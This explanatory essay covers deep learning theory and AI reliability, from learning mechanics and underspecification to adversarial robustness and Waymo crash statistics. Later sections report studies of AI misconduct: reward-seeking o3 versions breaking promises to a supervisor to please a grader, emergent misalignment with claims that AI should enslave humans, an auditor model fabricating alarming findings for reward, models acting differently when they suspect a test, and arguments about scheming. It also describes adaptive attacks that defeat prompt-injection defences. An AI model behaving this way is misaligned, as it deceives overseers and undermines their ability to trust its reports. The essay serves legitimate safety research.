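In April 2026, Simon and colleagues proposed that results like these are the start of a science they call learning mechanics. They compare it to the branches of physics that describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every molecule. The theory would describe training with a few aggregate quantities, such as the loss and the sharpness, and researchers would judge it by how well its predictions match experiments.

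The generalisation bounds have to hold for every distribution, whereas learning mechanics would accurately predict what typically happens, using assumptions about the data and approximations that experiments have tested. A simple example is the formula for double descent in linear regression, which gives the average error only for normally distributed inputs. Theorists can also predict the average test error of linearised networks from the kernel and the structure of the data. The theorems that rule out tight bounds don't rule out such predictions, because they concern guarantees across many distributions.

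One of the programme's falsifiable hypotheses is that finite networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, so making a network smaller saves money but generally makes it worse. Simon and colleagues say that finding a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would refute this. They also expect the theory to fail for some small or specially constructed networks, and want its scope to be explicit.

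### Objections and replies

*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response, accepts that there may be a theory of some aspects of deep learning but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Its main complaint is that existing research mostly explains results that were already known. It treats the maximal update parametrisation as the notable exception, but adds that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or from a simple toy model. The short calculation for a single hidden unit supports the point about the toy model. But a calculation that lets engineers set the step size of a model before training it is still useful theory, even if it is simple.

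Simon and colleagues anticipate the objection that current theory is too primitive for large language models. They agree that a complete theory will take considerable time, but argue that partial theories can be useful sooner. Their examples include scaling laws, rules for choosing training settings, and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. They also respond to critics who point out that decades of work have not produced a theory. They answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are cheap and can measure everything, and that other sciences also took decades to mature.

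Scaling laws are the weakest of these examples, since researchers found them by experiment and still cannot derive them. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, says that theorists now have scaling laws and some understanding of infinite networks, but only a very rudimentary account of how SGD produces capable systems.

Another objection is that researchers need a theory of data instead. In a comment on *Quick Paper Review*, one reader argues that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about large models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer replies that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary. Liu and colleagues' experiments support this, since changing only the starting weights was enough to produce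 a bad network.

Some people also expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to do so in isolation, and expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves. Their prediction about AI working in isolation is less convincing after Anthropic's October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. But that problem was precisely stated, whereas deep learning theorists are still deciding which quantities a theory should predict.

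### What an average-case theory could not certify

Even a very accurate average-case theory would not guarantee that a particular network is safe to use. Suppose it correctly predicts that networks trained in a certain way have an average population error of 1%. Without further information, we can conclude only that at most one in ten of them has an error of 10% or more. A theory that also predicted how much the errors vary could tighten this bound, but it would still describe a collection of networks rather than the one we have.

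A theory of ordinary training can fail on networks trained in unusual ways. It might correctly predict that plain SGD gives Liu and colleagues' ResNet18 an accuracy of about 85% on CIFAR-10. But its prediction would be almost 30 points off for the network that had first memorised random labels, unless it took the starting weights into account. A test set would reveal the difference. *Quick Paper Review* makes a similar point about auditing, arguing that learning mechanics does not aim to identify the algorithm a given network has learned.

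Rare failures are hard to detect with either a test set or a scaling law. If a fault affects one prompt in a million and adds 10 bits to the loss on those prompts, it raises the average loss by 0.00001 bits, which is far too little to show up in a scaling law. A test set of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including a prompt that triggers the fault.

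## What the missing theory means for reliability

Every bound and test score in the previous sections assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the examples used to calculate it. In practice they often don't, and two networks with the same test error can then behave very differently. To predict how they will behave, we would need to know which functions training tends to produce, and we don't yet have a theory of that. Developers of language models have the same problem when several kinds of behaviour would earn the same reward in training but the developers intended only some of them.

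### What a guarantee is worth after a shift

A bound for one distribution still implies something about another if the two overlap enough. Write $P$ for the distribution behind the training and test data, and $Q$ for the one the network meets in use. If no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, then

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le c\;\mathrm{err}_P(h),$$

because each mistake becomes at most $c$ times as frequent. With an error of 1% and $c=10$, the error in use is at most 10%. But no such $c$ exists if $Q$ includes inputs that never occur under $P$. If a fraction $q$ of inputs are new in this sense and the rest follow $P$, we can conclude only that

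$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le(1-q)\,\mathrm{err}_P(h)+q .$$

If 5% of inputs are new, the bound rises from 1% to about 6%. The last term allows for the network getting every new input wrong, since its performance on $P$ gives no information about them. Even small shifts can reduce accuracy substantially. Every model that Recht and colleagues tested lost at least 11 points of accuracy on their rebuilt ImageNet test set. A better bound would require knowing something about how the network extrapolates, which depends on its inductive bias.

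### Networks that tie on the test set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with about the same test error. These networks may behave differently on other distributions. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the task. In one such conflict, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped to predict the labels, so we would expect any well-trained network to use them, and to fail in the same way without them. With underspecification, some network does as well as the others on the test set and also works on the other distribution, but training may return a different one.

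A model with two weights shows this. Suppose it predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ describes an object's shape and $x_2$ its colour. In the training data the two features are always equal, and the label is their common value, so any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit perfectly. Every gradient is a multiple of $(1,1)$, so training changes both weights equally and $w_1-w_2$ keeps its starting value. For an object with $x=(1,-1)$, the trained model outputs $w_1-w_2$. Its random starting weights therefore determine whether it follows shape or colour, and no test set from the original distribution could reveal which.

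D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in production-grade networks for images, medical scans, language and health records. They changed only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then ran stress tests, which compared performance between groups of people, measured it on altered or newly collected data, or used pairs of inputs that differed in one respect. In every application, networks that scored equally on the ordinary test set differed on the stress tests. If the only problem had been that the training data was wrong for the task, all the networks should have got worse together.

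More recent work has found this kind of variation in predictions for individual patients. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes a simulated patient with a true risk of 38.1%, whose predicted risk varied across 100 training runs even when only the random seed changed. Neural networks varied more than logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, although both met the study's standard for overall performance. An average over thousands of patients can be stable even when each patient's prediction depends partly on chance.

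### Training runs that differ only in rounding

A change much smaller than a new random seed can alter the result of training. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) recounts an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent substantially changed the final network's performance. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that changing a single weight early in training makes otherwise identical runs diverge. The sensitivity fades quickly as training proceeds, and pretrained networks are far more stable.

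However, pretraining does not remove the problem when developers then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A tiny change in the weights can change the answers that the model later trains on, so differences can grow.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how often a model acknowledged its failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine four numbers to reach a target, such as $2\times3+5\times7=41$. The reward depended on whether it solved the puzzle, not on whether it acknowledged failure. Across 20 runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures acknowledged ranged from 26% to 90%.

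They then fixed the seed and the order of the data, and changed only how the computer divided each batch for processing. This would not affect the gradient in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Six ways of dividing the batch produced solve rates between 33% and 46%, and acknowledgement rates between 19% and 85%. Repeating one of them five times gave the same result to the last bit, so rounding must explain the differences.

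Feng and colleagues also trained models to use a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. So the unstable behaviours are those that training does not determine, like the choice between shape and colour. A penalty that kept the model close to its starting behaviour on failed attempts made acknowledgement much more consistent, but the 1.5-billion-weight models then solved fewer puzzles.

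Hardware faults are another possible source of such differences. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes experiments that corrupted single bits of a calculation in about one in ten training steps. For most bit positions, the loss on held-out text stayed close to normal, but the weights shifted in every case. The experiments did not test whether the models' behaviour changed in other ways, and a developer who monitored only the loss would have no reason to check for such changes.

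### Adversarial examples

Underspecified networks differ from one another in unfamiliar conditions. Adversarial examples are a more uniform weakness: inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network fail. A linear score $w\cdot x$ shows why small changes can have a large effect. If we change each of $d$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the total change is

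$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^d|w_i| .$$

When an image's $d$ input values are changed in random directions, the effects on the network's output mostly cancel. If the weights are all about the same size, a deliberate change to the image affects the output about $\sqrt d$ times as much as a typical random one, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10 images. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, but an attacker can calculate that direction from the gradient. A network can therefore have a low error on ordinary test images even if there is a misclassified image very close to each of them.

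Unlike in the puzzle-solving models, the random seed seems to matter little here. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured how far an image must move to change a network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, this distance varied less across five training seeds than across images. These networks' vulnerability is evidently a systematic result of training.

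The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates altered images at every step and trains the network to classify them correctly. Strong attacks need several gradient calculations per image, so researchers often use a single-step attack to save time. This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the weak one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to prevent this and openly states the limits of its evidence. Four runs without catastrophic overfitting are compatible with a rate as high as 53%, because at that rate all four runs would still avoid it about 5% of the time ($0.47^4\approx0.05$). In one run, robustness disappeared on the test images but stayed high on the validation images, and no known statistic from the validation images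 would have given a warning.

Language models have the same weakness. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompts designed to make a model break its rules or obey hidden instructions. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

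One kind of guarantee is available for images. Instead of asking a network for one answer, we can add random noise to the image many times and take the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel and the network gives the winning class with probability $p>\tfrac12$, no change to the image of length less than

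$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$ this is about 1.16. The theorem holds for any network, so it needs no theory of training. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, and changes like rotating the image slightly can be much longer than the limit.

### A safety record for driverless cars

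Engineers can also establish reliability by measuring a system in use. The driverless taxi company Waymo has one of the largest records of this kind. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's taxis had about 185 injury-causing crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance alone would typically change a count of 185 by about 14, so it can't explain the difference.

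Comparing Waymo with human drivers is harder to get right, but an independent study also favours Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, so the national average would have been a poor forecast for that city.

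On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing this and a separate incident in which a car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It had paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents and made changes, but the regulator says its cars kept entering construction zones.

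These incidents are consistent with the 82% figure, because an average over all miles contains little information about rare situations. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 million of the recorded miles were on freeways and that a car meets a closure once every 100,000 miles. The record would then include only about 50 closures, and even if the cars had handled them all correctly, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

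Very serious crashes raise a similar problem. If a type of crash had never happened in 270 million miles, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The death rate on American roads is about the same, so 270 million miles without a death would barely be enough to show that a driver's death rate is below average.

These calculations also assume that failures are independent and that the system does not change. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, as the three at Burlingame did, so their failures are not independent. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the current version may differ from the ones that drove most of the miles. Remote staff also help cars that run into difficulty. The record is therefore strong evidence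 that Waymo's whole service has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have on the roads where it has mostly driven. It is weaker evidence about a new version or a new type of road.

### Which lesson a language model learns

Crashes are easy to recognise, but developers of language models also want to know what behaviour a model has learned. This is harder to tell, because the same training can produce more than one behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers found a simple case in a video game where an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right, which had earned the same rewards in training as going for the coin.

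Betley and colleagues found a more surprising case in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not have this effect.

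The original examples were consistent with at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be harmful to the user", and fine-tuning often taught the second, broader one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later investigated why, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To confine the bad behaviour to medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics. Without the penalty, training produced the broader solution, which reached a lower loss for the same size of weight change and was less sensitive to random changes in the weights. This resembles the bias towards small norms and flat minima in simpler models, but nobody predicted emergent misalignment from those results.

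Good behaviour can also generalise. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that OpenAI improved a model's results on several other alignment tests by rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien replicated this with one open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. A developer therefore can't assume that training will generalise as far in one model as it did in another.

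### Behaviour that follows the grader

Almost any reinforcement learning can teach a model to do whatever the grader will score highly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers cheating on a programming test, concludes that the grader would notice, and so solves the problem properly. Its output looks the same as that of a model that never considered cheating.

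*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart by changing what they believe about the grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the first copy breaks the promise more often than the second, the model is following the grader more than the leadership.

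They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when documents said grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when documents said grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 other programming tests, the later versions also followed the grader's supposed coding style preferences more than those of users or developers. When two authorities disagreed and no grader was involved, the models' preference between them changed little during training. The released o3 had further training, so these numbers do not apply to it.

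The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One attempt by a single researcher can't settle why, but it shows that we can't infer reward-seeking just from knowing that a model had this type of training.

Theorists are now trying to work out when reward-seeking should appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework by van der Weij and colleagues that splits the change in how often a model shows a trait into separate training pressures. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very unlikely.

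A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 2,000 steps, split evenly between environments, and each step makes any strategy that works in that step's environment 1% more likely relative to the others. A general strategy gains from all 2,000 steps, which multiplies its odds by about 440 million. A strategy that works in only one environment gains from 1,000 steps if there are two environments, a factor of about 21,000, and from 200 steps if there are ten, a factor of about 7. If the general strategy starts out a million times less likely than the specific ones, it ends up about 50 times less likely with two environments, but about 60 times more likely with ten. More varied training data, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, would not work here, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader would get a high reward in the new environments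 as well.

### The counting argument for scheming

An extreme possibility is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith put the probability of this at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train models that pursue goals and understand their own situation. One of his reasons is a counting argument, which in its strict form goes roughly as follows.

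1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward, because behaving well in training helps it reach that goal.
3. So more of the possible models that get a high reward are schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith put more weight on a vaguer version, in which the many ways of being a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid producing one.

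Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. A network that generalises has to give specific outputs on new inputs, whereas one that overfits can give almost any output. So more functions overfit than generalise, and by this reasoning SGD should find one that overfits. It usually doesn't, so the number of functions of a given kind can't by itself show that SGD is likely to find one. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

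The first premise assumes that a trained network has something like a separate goal, which could vary while the rest of the network stays the same. Belrose and Pope doubt this, and think that "goals" only loosely summarise many learned behaviours. Recent experiments give them some support. Feng and colleagues found that even acknowledging a failure has several stages that can break separately, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of input and not others. But a model could pursue one goal consistently across many tasks, and larger models may do so more than the small ones in Feng's experiments.

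The second premise requires scheming to advance nearly every long-term goal. For that, the model would need to detect that it was in training, and its goal would have to survive that training. Scheming also takes more computation, because the model has to infer each time that good behaviour serves its goal. Training might select against this extra computation, but nobody has measured how strongly.

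The move from the third step to the conclusion requires SGD to treat all the possible models as roughly equally likely. The overfitting example shows that it doesn't. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that a proper counting argument gives simpler algorithms more weight, and that this version correctly predicts that networks generalise. In terms of the volume hypothesis, suppose that each of $M$ scheming goals takes $k$ more bits to describe than the one intended goal, and that every extra bit halves the volume. The odds of a schemer are then

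$$M\,2^{-k}.$$

With a million possible goals, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming if $k=10$, about even if $k=20$, and about 1,000 to 1 against if $k=30$. Nobody knows how to measure $M$ or $k$ in a real network, so the formula can support either Carlsmith's estimate or a much lower one.

We also can't infer which is right from the success of ordinary generalisation. In the counting argument for guess and check, more data eliminates the networks that overfit, because they make mistakes on it. A successful schemer makes no mistakes on the training distribution, so more data of the same kind doesn't eliminate it, and the odds between it and an honest model stay the same as under the prior. Belrose and Pope's example refutes the strict counting argument, but it doesn't by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

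The volume version also assumes that SGD samples networks in proportion to their volume, which the experiments with small image networks contradict. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, and predicts that training moves from simple policies with low rewards to more complex ones with higher rewards. The prediction held in a small grid world. If it also holds for language models, a scheming policy would appear only if it earned enough extra reward to make up for its complexity. Both sides of the debate therefore need to work out whether honest behaviour is simpler for a network to represent.

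### What developers use in place of a theory

Developers mainly rely on evaluations, many of which are now automatic. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes systems in which one language model questions another in many scenarios to look for worrying behaviour. The scenarios are often unrealistic, and these systems largely fail on models that researchers have trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang used reinforcement learning to improve a small auditor until it matched a much larger one. In their early attempts, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings because these earned a high reward. They first had to correct this behaviour, which was a version of the problem the auditor was meant to detect.

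Evaluations also have a more basic limit. If a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, more tests of that kind only show that it behaves well on tests. This has already affected attempts to measure reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and sided with the user. They fine-tuned the models to change their beliefs, partly to avoid this problem. This is clever, but it requires access to the weights and produces evidence about modified copies of the model.

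Some developers now combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. In a 2024 report, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument that a safety case for AI could use.

A developer can argue that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one even if the model tried, or that the model would not try. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. Developers can test controls, like other security measures, by having people or other models try to defeat them. The argument that the model would not try most needs a theory of generalisation, because it has to cover situations that the developer cannot reproduce in a test.

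Formal verification offers much stronger guarantees for ordinary software. It uses a computer-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input. Such proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

Researchers can verify some properties of neural networks too. In 2017 Katz and colleagues did this for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which gives up to $2^{300}$ combinations. A good algorithm can rule out most of them, but the general problem is NP-complete. Verification also requires a precise statement of what the network should do. Engineers could write one for the aircraft networks because these had only a handful of inputs with clear meanings, such as distance and speed. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly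 when an image contains a pedestrian, or one over text that is true exactly when an answer is honest.

Verifying the training software would not solve this, because correct software can produce networks that behave very differently. Feng and colleagues divided a batch in six ways, all of which compute the same gradient in exact arithmetic. A proof that the program implements that calculation correctly, apart from rounding, would cover both the model that acknowledged 19% of its failures and the one that acknowledged 85%.
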